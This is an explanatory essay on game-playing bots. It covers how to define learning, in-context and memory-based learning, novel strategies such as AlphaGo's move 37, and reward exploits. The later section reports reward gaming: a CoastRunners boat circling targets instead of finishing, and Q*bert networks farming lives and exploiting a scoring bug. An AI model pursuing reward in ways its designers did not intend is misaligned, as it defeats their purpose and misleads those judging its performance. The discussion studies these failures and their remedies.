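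Suppose a bot attacks when its health is above 50 and defends otherwise, and its health can always fall or recover. Four moments of a fight might look like this:

| Health | Action | Base agent, choosing between "always attack" and "always defend" | Base agent, choosing among rules of the form "attack above $N$, otherwise defend" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Attack | Always attack | $N = 50$ |
| 60 | Attack | Always attack | $N = 50$ |
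| 40 | Defend | Always defend | $N = 50$ |
| 70 | Attack | Always attack | $N = 50$ |

If the base set contains only "always attack" and "always defend", the bot switches twice in four moments and will never stop switching, so it is a continual learning agent. If the base set is the threshold rules instead, the same bot, with its code unchanged, follows $N = 50$ from beginning to end and never switches.

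Another bot might raise $N$ by 5 after every loss and lower it by 5 after every win. It switches among the threshold rules, and most people would say it learns. But its whole procedure, including the adjustments, is also a single function from histories to actions. If the base set contains that function, this bot never switches either. The same argument applies to Q-learning or any other learning program.

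Conversely, Abel and colleagues prove that for any agent in any environment, there are infinitely many base sets that generate the agent without containing it. Suppose all the histories that can occur are numbered. One base agent acts like the original agent after even-numbered histories and differently after odd-numbered ones, and a second does the reverse. Neither is the original agent, but a learning rule that checks the number of the current history and picks whichever base agent is right will reproduce the original exactly. The same method works with three base agents that are each right after every third history, or with any larger number, so there are infinitely many such sets.

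Mathematically, even a bot that attacks at every step, whatever it observes, counts as searching through some base set, although nobody would describe it that way. A claim that a bot learns is therefore incomplete until someone names the base set.

Abel and colleagues deny that this makes the definition empty. They conjecture that every definition of learning will depend on some such reference point, and argue that engineering usually suggests a sensible one, such as all possible parameter settings of a particular neural network. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) quotes a similar remark made in 1963 by the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, that every system is adaptive to something and what matters is what it is adaptive to. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows the options by letting a policy depend only on the bot's current summary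 of its history, so the learning rule has to account for everything else.

For game-playing bots, a natural choice is to look at what the program keeps when a game ends. Each possible content of that storage, held fixed, gives one base agent. The bot with $N = 50$ written into its code is then scripted, and the bot that saves a new $N$ after every result learns. This is still a convention, but it matches what players usually want to know, which is whether today's game will change how their opponent plays tomorrow.

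### Tables, difficulty settings and frozen policies

Samuel's table of positions counts as learning by this standard, because it persisted from game to game and changed which moves the program chose. Each entry recorded a search that the program could have repeated, but it could not have repeated them all in the time it had for a move. Which positions it had stored also depended on the games it had played. A chess engine's hash table also stores search results, but if the engine clears the table before each game, nothing in it carries over to the next.

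Adaptive difficulty is harder to classify. A racing game might have five speed settings for the computer's drivers, move them up a setting when the player wins and down when the player loses, and save the setting between sessions. Results change the drivers' policy lastingly and according to a rule, so the drivers learn. By Mitchell's definition, they learn if performance is measured by how close the races are, but not if it is measured by how many races they win. The policy space contains only five policies, which limits what the drivers can learn but doesn't show that they don't learn. People may still hesitate to call this learning because the studio can test all five policies before release, so nothing surprising can come of it.

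When a studio uses a genetic algorithm such as van Waveren's to tune a bot's preferences before release, only the tuning program learns, not the released bot. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way, counting the training process as an agent but generally not the policy it produces, because a frozen policy won't adapt if the effects of its actions change.

Many of the best-known game-playing systems had learned a great deal before they competed, but their policies were frozen during competition, so they did not learn from their opponents. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) lists TD-Gammon, which played backgammon; AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol; OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team battle game *Dota 2*; and GT Sophy, which outperformed professional players of the racing game *Gran Turismo*.

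Freezing hurts a bot's results in some games but not others. Schaeffer's team has solved checkers, and Behdin and colleagues note that further learning could not improve its program's win rate. In a game that keeps changing, a bot that stops learning falls behind. Abel and colleagues tested this with ten versions of a small grid game that had different walls and rewards. At every step, the game had a one in a thousand chance of switching to another version without notice to the bot. A Q-learning bot with a constant learning rate earned more reward than one whose learning rate shrank to zero. Watkins and Dayan's guarantee for a shrinking rate applies only if the game stays the same.

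A company can also replace frozen policies so quickly that whether a system counts as learning depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Behdin and colleagues describe Cursor Tab, a service that suggests code to programmers and trains on whether they accept its suggestions. Its developers need only one and a half to two hours to release a model and collect the data for the next. The service as a whole learns, even if no single model changes while in use. A game studio could update its opponents the same way.

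### In-context learning

A frozen network can still change how it plays during a game. Its output depends on its input, so if the input includes a record of the game so far, each new event can alter the next action. This is called in-context learning, a term that *Nested Learning* (2025) traces to work on language models in 2020, where it meant inferring and performing a new task from the context alone, for instance from a few examples.

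A network trained at rock-paper-scissors against thousands of opponents with different habits might face a new opponent who plays rock in eight of the first ten rounds. The network would begin to play paper most of the time, although none of its parameters had changed. If someone deleted the record of those ten rounds, it would go back to playing each move a third of the time.

Arguably, this network has only recognised a kind of opponent it met in training. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) reached a similar conclusion mathematically in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*. They found that when the training data is a mixture of hidden tasks, in-context learning is more about identifying the task than learning it.

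But recognition does not explain every case. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) describes a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, that trained only on random decision problems with nine states. The researchers then froze the network and gave it a task it had not trained on, in which a bot must cross a three-by-three grid beside a cliff. A separate list of numbers determined how the bot moved. After every 20 steps, the frozen network took those steps as input and produced a new list, in effect acting as the bot's learning rule. The bot reached the goal in every test episode, on average within 0.06 steps of the best possible 4.50. Its results matched those of SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, to two decimal places.

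*Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) calls this kind of change fixed-parameter adaptation, and its examples include DeepMind's AdA, which adapts to new tasks about as quickly as people do.

Whether the parameters stay fixed is partly a matter of description. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that running a transformer block with a context is mathematically equivalent to running it without the context but with slightly different weights. An observer could therefore describe the rock-paper-scissors network as a fixed function of a growing record or as a function whose weights change after every round, and both descriptions would predict the same moves.

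In-context learning differs from Q-learning in how long the change lasts. The network has a frozen policy but learns in context during each match, and it starts the next match with an empty record. It therefore switches among base agents during a match if these are simple strategies such as "mostly play paper", but never switches if they are the policies that different contents of its lasting storage would produce.

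### A language model that keeps notes

The line between scripted and learning agents is harder to draw when a model with frozen parameters can save information outside them. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning in language-model agents in a way that counts updates to stored files equally with updates to parameters. *Memento-Skills* (2026) uses the term "deployment-time learning" for systems whose parameters stay frozen while an external memory grows.

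Memory can substantially improve an agent's performance without any change to its model's weights. In *From Player to Master* (2026), a frozen language model played a poker game with and without a memory that a second system updated after each game. It scored −1.36 without the memory and 2.03 with the best version of it. The agent in *Learning on the Job* (2026) stored verdicts and corrections on its past work, then solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed.

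*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) followed such learning in detail. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, has to work out what each action does, and must clear each level to reach the next. Wu and colleagues let frozen models write scripts and notes while playing. The strongest run cleared all 183 levels of the 25 public games.

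In one of these games, the horizontal controls are mirrored, and the direction that brings two markers together reverses between levels 4 and 5, then reverses back on level 6. In three runs, the same model used the level 4 direction on level 5 and failed at first. In one run, it corrected the stored value, used the corrected value on level 6 and failed again. In the other two, it rewrote its script to work out the direction on each level, and it found the level 6 direction within a few actions. What the model had written earlier changed how it played later, although its parameters stayed the same throughout.

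This player learns, using the files as its lasting storage. It would lose what it had learned if someone deleted the files, just as a Q-learning bot would if it lost its table. The player carried what it learned from level to level within a game but not from one game to the next, because the software gave each game its own folder and the model could not see the other games' files.

### A line or a continuum

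Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, proposes a continuum instead of a dividing line. It runs from a fixed procedure through a parameterized policy and a planner to an open-ended policy generator. With each step, designers leave more of the program's behaviour to be settled while it runs. A state machine would be near the beginning. The numerical weapon preferences in *Quake III Arena* come a little later, followed by the planner in *F.E.A.R.*, and a language model that writes its own scripts for an unfamiliar puzzle is near the far end.

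The continuum reflects how well designers can foresee a bot's behavior, which a line between scripted and learning bots leaves out. The planner and the state machine are both scripted, but their designers can foresee far less of what the planner will do. Foster argues that this affects testing, because developers can inspect a policy that exists before release but have to check the generator if the program will create policies as it runs.

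As an account of learning, though, the proposal orders bots by the wrong property. Deep Blue planned but did not learn, while Samuel's program learned by adjusting the weights of a formula. The racing game with five speed settings also learns, although its designers decided almost everything in advance. Foster acknowledges that learning systems complicate the scheme, since reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that designers did not anticipate, and a language model is a fixed function once trained. The proposal also lacks a way to measure how far along the continuum a program is.

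A sharp line works better for factual disputes. Once people agree on a base set and a period, such as one match or one year, the question of whether experience changed the bot's policy has a yes or no answer. How much the bot could have changed is a separate question about its policy space. Available actions, permissions and computing power limit even Foster's open-ended generators.

### Checks that an observer can run

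One way to test whether a bot learns is to let one copy play many games, reset another to its original state, and then run both against the same opponents. If the experienced copy wins 60 games out of 100 and the fresh one wins 50, the difference may well be chance, but 600 wins against 500 out of 1,000 would be hard to explain that way. A real difference shows that something the bot kept affects its play. This need not be learning, since a faulty clock or a weapon that arrives every ten matches could also make the two copies perform differently. If there is no difference, the bot may still have learned something that it had no chance to use against these opponents, or the reset may have missed data on the company's server.

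Replaying identical inputs gives the observer more control, but the results are easy to misread. If someone restores a bot to an earlier state, including its random number generator, and replays everything it received from then on, even a learning bot will repeat its actions exactly, because it will learn the same things at the same moments. Identical behaviour therefore shows only that the program is deterministic. A more informative test is to give the same short recording to two copies of the bot with different pasts. If they use the same random numbers and still act differently, they have kept something from those pasts. Clearing the record of the current game beforehand rules out in-context learning as the explanation. Few players can run this test on a commercial game, because they can't control everything the bot receives.

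Changing the opponent or the rewards tests whether a bot responds to the consequences of its actions. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced a demanding version of this test. A bot first learns a task with two goals, one of which gives a higher reward. The experimenters then lower the reward at that goal so that the other becomes the better choice, and let the bot practise only near the changed goal, where a one-way passage keeps it from seeing anything else. Finally, they start it elsewhere and record whether it heads for the other goal. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) explains that the bot's weights must stay frozen in this last phase so that it can't learn from the test.

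A bot that passes has used what it learned in one place to change its behaviour in others. A bot that fails may still be a learner, because basic Q-learning changes only the value of the action just taken, so its values far from the changed goal would stay the same. A scripted bot can appear to adapt if its designers prepared for the change, as with the locked behaviours in *Alien: Isolation*. The observer should therefore pick a change that nobody is likely to have prepared for, such as an arbitrary new scoring rule.

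Giving a bot false payoffs can also show that its improvement had little to do with reward. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave frozen language models their own past attempts at programming problems and at tasks in a simulated science laboratory, with the score of each attempt. The models improved, but they improved almost as much when the researchers reversed the scores, replaced them with random ones or left them out. Past attempts helped in 147 of 360 pairings of a model with a programming problem, but true scores beat both reversed and random ones in only 14. The models mostly imitated what they saw. One model reproduced an earlier program 16% of the time without seeing its past programs and 34% of the time when shown them, and labelling every program a failure barely reduced the copying. Kwon and colleagues did not test very large models,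 which may make better use of the scores.

The most direct way to check whether a bot learns is to inspect what it writes to storage. If the parameter file is identical before and after a thousand games, the bot has not learned by changing those parameters, though it may have written notes somewhere else. A changed file is not enough to show learning, because the bot may never read it. To find out, the observer can copy the file into a fresh bot. If the fresh bot then plays like the experienced one, the file holds what was learned.

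A bot's readable files can show what it learned as well as where it stored that knowledge. Wu and colleagues saw the mirrored direction change from a fixed value into a setting. They also found that the models abandoned 74% of the scripts they had written before a change of level. The models could do without them because a complete log of the game let them work out the contents again. An observer who deleted the scripts but left the log would therefore underestimate how much the model could recover.

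None of these checks can show that a bot has stopped learning for good. A bot that has played the same way for a thousand games might change in the next one. Abel and colleagues proved that no general procedure can decide, for every bot, environment and base set, whether the bot will ever settle on one base agent. For a particular bot, however, it is often possible to tell from the code, because a program with no instruction that alters its lasting storage will keep the same policy however long it plays.

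## New strategies found inside the rules

A bot that learns may still learn only what people could have told it. Here, a strategy counts as new if it is legal, it works, and it appears neither in the bot's code nor in any examples its designers gave it. This excludes a blunder by Shannon's random player, even if it is unprecedented, because it doesn't work, and a good opening from a stored book, because somebody put it there.

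A strategy can meet this definition and still be familiar to people. Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, called an idea psychologically creative if it is new to whoever has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. A bot that rediscovers a known tactic has found a good idea without help, but its designers could have supplied it.

Boden also distinguished exploring a space of possibilities from transforming it. A composer who writes an unusual melody in C major explores what the rules of that key allow. The composers who gave up keys altogether changed the rules, which allowed music that the old rules had excluded. In chess, a player who finds a new sacrifice explores the game, while the people who introduced castling transformed it.

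### TD-Gammon and the opening rolls

In 1992, Gerald Tesauro of IBM developed TD-Gammon, a neural network that plays backgammon. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) places it in the tradition of Shannon's chess proposal and Samuel's checkers program. Like Samuel's program, it adjusted its estimate for each position towards its later estimates. The final version trained on 1.5 million games against itself.

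Backgammon players roll dice to race their checkers around a board of 24 points. If an opponent lands on a point holding a single checker, that checker goes back to the start. With an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, players usually played the 1 by moving a checker from their 6-point to their 5-point, which is called slotting. If the checker isn't hit, the player has a good chance of securing a valuable point on the next turn, but 15 of the opponent's 36 possible rolls hit it. TD-Gammon rated splitting higher, which means using the 1 to move one of the two rearmost checkers from the 24-point to the 23-point. According to the encyclopedia article *TD Gammon*, tournament players tried splitting with success, and within a few years slotting had disappeared from tournaments.

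Splitting was already known to be legal, so TD-Gammon contributed a better estimate of its value. Adoption by experts is imperfect evidence that the estimate was right, since dice make results noisy and players follow fashions. But the experts had little reason to defer to the program, which they could still beat. An early version lost to human experts by an average of a quarter of a point per game over 51 games, and in 1998 the program lost a 100-game series to the world champion by eight points. A bot can therefore improve on the best players' judgment in one part of a game without being better than them overall.

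### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 world titles, in a five-game Go match in Seoul. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGo had learned how people play from thousands of expert games, then improved by playing against itself.

On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone, on the fifth line from the edge. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, one of AlphaGo's creators, says that players learn from a young age to play this move only on the third or fourth line. Some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, who also worked on AlphaGo, was watching with colleagues in London. Many of them couldn't explain the move, and they discussed the possible plan for the next hour or two.

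*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. About 325 points on the board were empty, so someone choosing at random would have played there about 30 times as often. Part of AlphaGo had learned to predict human moves, so the estimate is a reasonable measure of how far the move was from the examples AlphaGo had studied. It doesn't show that the move was good, because most moves that experts almost never play are bad.

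AlphaGo chose move 37 because of its search. Like AlphaZero's, this search favours moves to which the network assigns a high probability, so an unlikely move needs very good evaluations to be chosen. In the blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey infers that move 37 must have had a very high estimated value. That estimate came partly from a network that predicts the winner and partly from quick simulated games played to the end.

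Silver says that move 37 created a pattern in the middle of the board that eventually won the game. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, analysed the game with KataGo, a Go engine far stronger than any human, and found that AlphaGo's winning chances rose most sharply at move 50. A strong engine's estimate is already based on good play from both sides, so a good move hardly changes it, while a mistake by the opponent can change it a lot. The result therefore suggests that the game was still open after move 37 and that Lee's later play helped to decide it, but it doesn't show that move 37 was a poor move.

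### Tactics that people already knew

DeepMind's capture-the-flag agents learned tactics that people already knew. They played a version of *Quake III Arena* in which each team tries to steal the other's flag and bring it home. The game's scripted bots can read positions from the game's memory, but these agents received only the pixels on the screen and the game's points. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, 2018) describes how DeepMind trained a population of them. The reward for winning is rare and comes late, so each agent also learned its own internal reward signal to supplement it.

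The agents learned to navigate the maps, follow teammates and defend their territory. In a large tournament they had a higher win rate than strong human players, both as teammates and as opponents. The win rate doesn't show how much of this was due to tactics, because a program may also aim and react faster than a person. Van Waveren had slowed his own bots for that reason. Still, he had to write a rule for each thing his bots did, and these agents learned to defend a base without one.

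AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games. In the interview, Silver says that over 40 days of training it gradually found all the joseki, the corner sequences that Go players have refined over many centuries. It later dropped some of them in favour of its own, which professionals now study and use. It also won by 89 games to 11 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*.

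### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A surprising winning move might come from a calculation too long for any person, as many of Deep Blue's moves did, and so contain no idea that a player could learn and use elsewhere. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero's chess network for ideas that players could learn, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

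Much of what the network has learned is already familiar. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that it encodes many human chess concepts, although it never saw a human game. Schut and colleagues therefore had to separate what only AlphaZero knew from what players knew already:

1. They picked positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program preferred different moves. One version was 75 rating points stronger, enough to score about 61% against the other. The program must have learned whatever made the difference late in its training.
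2. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and lines that it rejected. They recorded the network's internal numbers, called activations, at each step.
3. They searched for a short list of weights that gave the preferred line a higher score than the rejected ones. Each such list was a candidate concept.
4. They tested whether another program could learn the concept from examples.
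5. They tested whether the concept was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

In symbols, the third step is

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here $v$ is the list of weights, and $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations at step $t$ of the preferred and the rejected line. A line's score is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by its weight. $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the total size of the weights, and keeping it small pushes most of them to zero. Suppose the network had only three activations, with values 2, 5 and 1 in the preferred line and 2, 3 and 4 in the rejected one. The weights 0, 1 and 0 would score the lines 5 and 3, so the second activation might represent something the plan is meant to achieve. Setting every weight to zero also satisfies the inequality, but it doesn't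 distinguish the two lines. For plans meant to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

The learning test used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student, chosen because it agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated a concept. The student trained on some of these positions and then tried to solve others. Students improved more from examples of a concept than from random positions out of AlphaZero's games, even though both came with AlphaZero's answers. The learning test eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts and the novelty test eliminated 27.1% of the rest, so about 17 in every 1,000 candidates would pass both.

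The novelty test compares games, which are an incomplete record of what players know, because a grandmaster may understand an idea that seldom comes up in play. The experiment with people is therefore more important.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve a set of puzzles, usually four for each concept. The researchers then showed them AlphaZero's solutions to these puzzles, without naming or explaining the concepts. Finally, the grandmasters tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

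| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters improved from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and only then retreated to e3. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, so a few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. Players have long known how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen, but AlphaZero combined the two in a new way.

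The results are encouraging but weaker than they look in the table. Of the 13 concepts tested, the grandmasters improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two. If improvement and decline were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be improvements about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small. For eight improvements, three ties and two declines with a net gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. A gain of 0.85 would still be hard to put down to chance alone, but the evidence would be much weaker.

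The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero solutions, although it had an equivalent one for the student programs. The grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves, which would help with any puzzle of this kind. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level are less susceptible because they look for unobvious ideas anyway. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. It gives some evidence that AlphaZero has ideas that people lacked and can learn, but it doesn't establish how many or which ones.

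### How people played Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go offers far more data, though without a controlled experiment. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game.

The researchers measured quality by comparing each move with the one KataGo would have played. If KataGo's move gave a 54% chance of winning and the player's gave 51%, the player's move scored 100 − 3 = 97. They measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence not in their records of earlier games, and they counted a game as more novel the earlier that move came.

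The quality of play had changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo, and then it rose sharply. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier, although the growing stock of recorded games makes that harder every year. The two changes were linked. Before AlphaGo, novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than familiar ones, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by about 0.60 points and novel ones by about 1.11, which reduced the gap to 0.09.

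Memorising engine moves could explain much of this, so Shin and colleagues tested for it. When they removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the quality of the rest still rose. Quality also improved in moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game has left the recorded sequences, and in replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred moves. They then added 600,000 engine moves to the records as if these had come before AlphaGo, so that copied sequences would no longer count as new, and the rise in novelty hardly changed.

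Memorisation therefore can't explain everything. The tests might not detect a player who copies a general habit, such as invading a corner early, without copying exact moves. But applying a general habit to new positions is close to what people mean by learning an idea.

The timing suggests but doesn't prove that the engines caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes stronger evidence from a natural experiment. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new engines, didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

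Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI had caused only a modest, short-lived disruption in opening moves. The diversity of openings has recently declined. These results are compatible with the findings of Shin and colleagues because Beheim concentrated on the first moves, especially the first two, and professionals can start in similar ways and still leave known paths by move ten.

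Cerioli and colleagues tracked a different measure, "tension", in professional games up to 2026. Tension is high when the fates of many groups of stones depend on each other, so that one move can affect several parts of the board. To calculate it, they had KataGo estimate who would own each point, added stones at random, and recorded which areas changed together. Tension in professional games peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed above its earlier level, closer to that of the engines.

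The rise began around 2008, however, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals. Cerioli and colleagues point out that early search-based programs such as Crazy Stone appeared around then, but the timing alone is weak evidence that they changed how professionals played. Higher tension also doesn't mean better play, since among amateurs it falls as players improve. The study supports the view that human style has moved closer to that of the engines, but it can't show how much of this change the engines caused.

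### The objection that every move already existed

A sceptic can accept all of this evidence and still deny that the bots made anything new. The rules of Go determine every legal move in every position, and therefore the whole game tree, which is the branching structure of all possible games. Move 37 was already in that tree before AlphaGo played it, so on this view AlphaGo discovered the move rather than creating it.

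The sceptic is right that AlphaGo added no new possibilities to Go, but no human player has either. Every joseki was in the game tree before a person first played it, just as every novel is one of the possible sequences of letters. Someone who thinks that Lee Sedol creates moves while AlphaGo only finds them needs a reason that doesn't depend on the tree. One possible reason, and perhaps a good one, is that Lee understands what he is doing.

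The objection also overlooks how little anyone can learn from the tree itself. Beheim notes that the first seven moves of Go alone allow about 94 quadrillion possible games. A complete list would include the best opening but not identify it. In poker, for example, the program Libratus beat top professionals in 2017 partly with huge overbets, sometimes around $10,000 into a pot of a few hundred. Noam Brown, who led the project, says in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that strong players had dismissed such bets because they associated them with bad players. Libratus's play showed that overbets work in the right spots and with the right mix of hands, and they have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

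Mathematics has the same structure, because the axioms already determine which proofs exist, including the Logic Theory Program's short proof. A program could in principle list all strings of symbols in order of length, check each one, and eventually print any proof that exists. Mathematicians still contribute the knowledge of which string is the proof, which can take centuries to find.

The comparison with mathematical proof overstates what the bots achieved in one respect. A reader can be certain of a proof after checking every line, and of a forced checkmate after checking every reply. But nobody can search the rest of the game tree to confirm that AlphaGo's move 37 was the best move. It was closer to a well-supported conjecture, with evidence from winning games and the judgement of later engines.

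Under Boden's distinction, whether these bots explored a space or transformed one depends on which space is meant. They only explored the set of legal games, since none of them changed a rule. Move 37 helped to transform the set of moves that professionals took seriously, because players now consider a shoulder hit on the fifth line reasonable. But that change took place among the players. AlphaGo Zero couldn't have broken with human convention as a rebellious professional might, because it had never learned the convention.

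All of these discoveries stayed within the bots' policy spaces, which no program can leave. AlphaGo also stayed within its interface, since it only named a point on the board. But it exceeded its designers' skill, because none of them could have beaten Lee Sedol, and their expectations, as the puzzled reaction in the room in London shows.

It also did what its designers wanted, but only because they wanted it to win and rewarded it for winning. The learning rule had no separate test for whether a move was good Go. If a bug in the scoring program had allowed an easier way to register a win, training would have reinforced exploiting it just as readily.

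## Exploits: winning in ways the designer did not intend

AlphaGo's reward matched its designers' purpose, but in many games the reward fits less well. An exploit is behaviour that earns reward or victory in a way the designer did not intend. Exploits become possible when the reward as written differs from what the designer wanted.

Suppose a boat-racing game awards 100 points once for finishing the race and 10 points for each pass through a group of targets beside the course. The targets reappear, so a boat that circles among them can collect 10 points every five seconds. An episode lasts 100 seconds and finishing takes nearly all of it, so there is no time to do both. Racing is worth 100 points and circling is worth 20 × 10 = 200. If the designer discounts later rewards by 1% per second, circling is worth more than three times as much as racing, about 123 points against 37, because the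 points for finishing arrive only at the end.

Early tests might not reveal the problem. A clumsy boat that needs 12.5 seconds per circle would score only 80 points from the targets, so it does better by racing. At ten seconds per circle the two policies score the same, and any faster boat scores more by circling. A small improvement in steering can therefore switch a bot from racing to circling. Researchers have seen similar abrupt changes in experiments, where more capable agents suddenly did much worse at what their designers wanted.

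In symbols, let $J_R(\pi)$ be the reward that a policy $\pi$ collects on average, and let $J_V(\pi)$ be how well it serves the designer's purpose, if anyone could measure that. There is room for an exploit if two policies satisfy

$$J_R(\pi_1) > J_R(\pi_2) \quad \text{and} \quad J_V(\pi_1) < J_V(\pi_2)$$

Here $\pi_1$ could be circling and $\pi_2$ racing. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* examines when two reward functions can never disagree like this. If the bot can choose only among deterministic policies, there are always some pairs that never disagree. This is little help in practice, because to check the reward against the purpose, the designer would have to write the purpose down as a number, and a designer who could do that could have used it as the reward.

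Raising the reward for finishing to 250 points fixes the problem only until someone lengthens the episode to 200 seconds, when circling earns 400. A more reliable fix is to change the shaping rewards, which are small rewards for progress towards a goal. Google DeepMind (2020) notes that these can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", which means giving every situation a number, such as metres of progress along the course, and rewarding the bot for the change in that number. Moving from 300 metres to 310 earns 10 points and drifting back loses 10, so without discounting a full circle earns nothing, however often the boat repeats it. DreamerV3's designers blocked the same loophole in *Minecraft* by rewarding each milestone only once, since a bot rewarded for every log might spend its games chopping wood.

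### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a real case much like the example. In *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game, players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. Human players generally understand that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the others. The OpenAI team assumed that the score would reflect this aim and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

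The trained bot found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally. In learning to circle, the bot had therefore found the better policy for the reward it was given.

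OpenAI suggested several remedies. A bot could learn from recordings of people, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race, people could rate its episodes as it trained, or it could train on many similar games and infer that racing games are usually about finishing. OpenAI warned that this inference might go wrong too. A bot that only copies people also has little chance of finding anything like move 37.

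### Two ways to score at *Q\*bert*

In *Q\*bert*, an arcade game from the early 1980s, a small orange creature hops around a pyramid of platforms while enemies chase it. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks to play the Atari version with an evolution strategy, a method from the 1970s that is simpler than Q-learning:

1. Start with random values for the network's 1.7 million parameters.
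2. Make 798 copies and add different random noise to each.
3. Let each copy play one episode, and rank the copies by score.
4. Average the best 50, giving more weight to higher ranks, and start again from the result.

Nothing in this procedure looks at how a copy earned its points. The networks came up with two odd ways of earning them.

In one exploit, the bot collects some points and then stops trying to complete the level. It waits until an enemy is right beside it and jumps off the platform. The enemy follows and dies. The bot loses a life, but killing the enemy yields enough points to earn an extra one, so it can keep repeating the cycle. This was possible because the researchers let each episode continue after the bot's first death, so that it could learn strategies that span several lives.

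The other relied on a bug. After completing the first level, the bot hops from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game fails to advance to the next level, the platforms blink, and the score rises to nearly a million. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why. The trick was unreliable, and 22 of 30 test episodes with the same network ended in low scores. Even so, the network averaged about 263,000 over all 30 episodes, compared with 12,775 for the best network from another evolution strategy.

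The same experiments included failures that could be mistaken for exploits. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, bots dived to the seabed, shot left and right, and soon died because they did not respond to their falling oxygen supply. This behaviour scores badly under the reward as written, so better training should remove it, while making exploits more likely.

The *Q\*bert* bot presumably went against the purpose of the game's programmers, who would have wanted players to clear levels. But it did what Chrabaszcz and colleagues wanted, which was to score highly, and they listed the discovery of the bug among their paper's contributions.

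### Hide-and-seek

In both of those games, the bot played against a fixed program. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put learning agents on both sides. One to three hiders and one to three seekers played in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. At each step, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents received no reward for touching a box or a ramp. For the first 40% of each game, neither side received any reward and the seekers could not move, so the hiders had time to prepare.

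The agents trained by self-play, and their strategies developed in six stages:

| Episodes so far | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away. |
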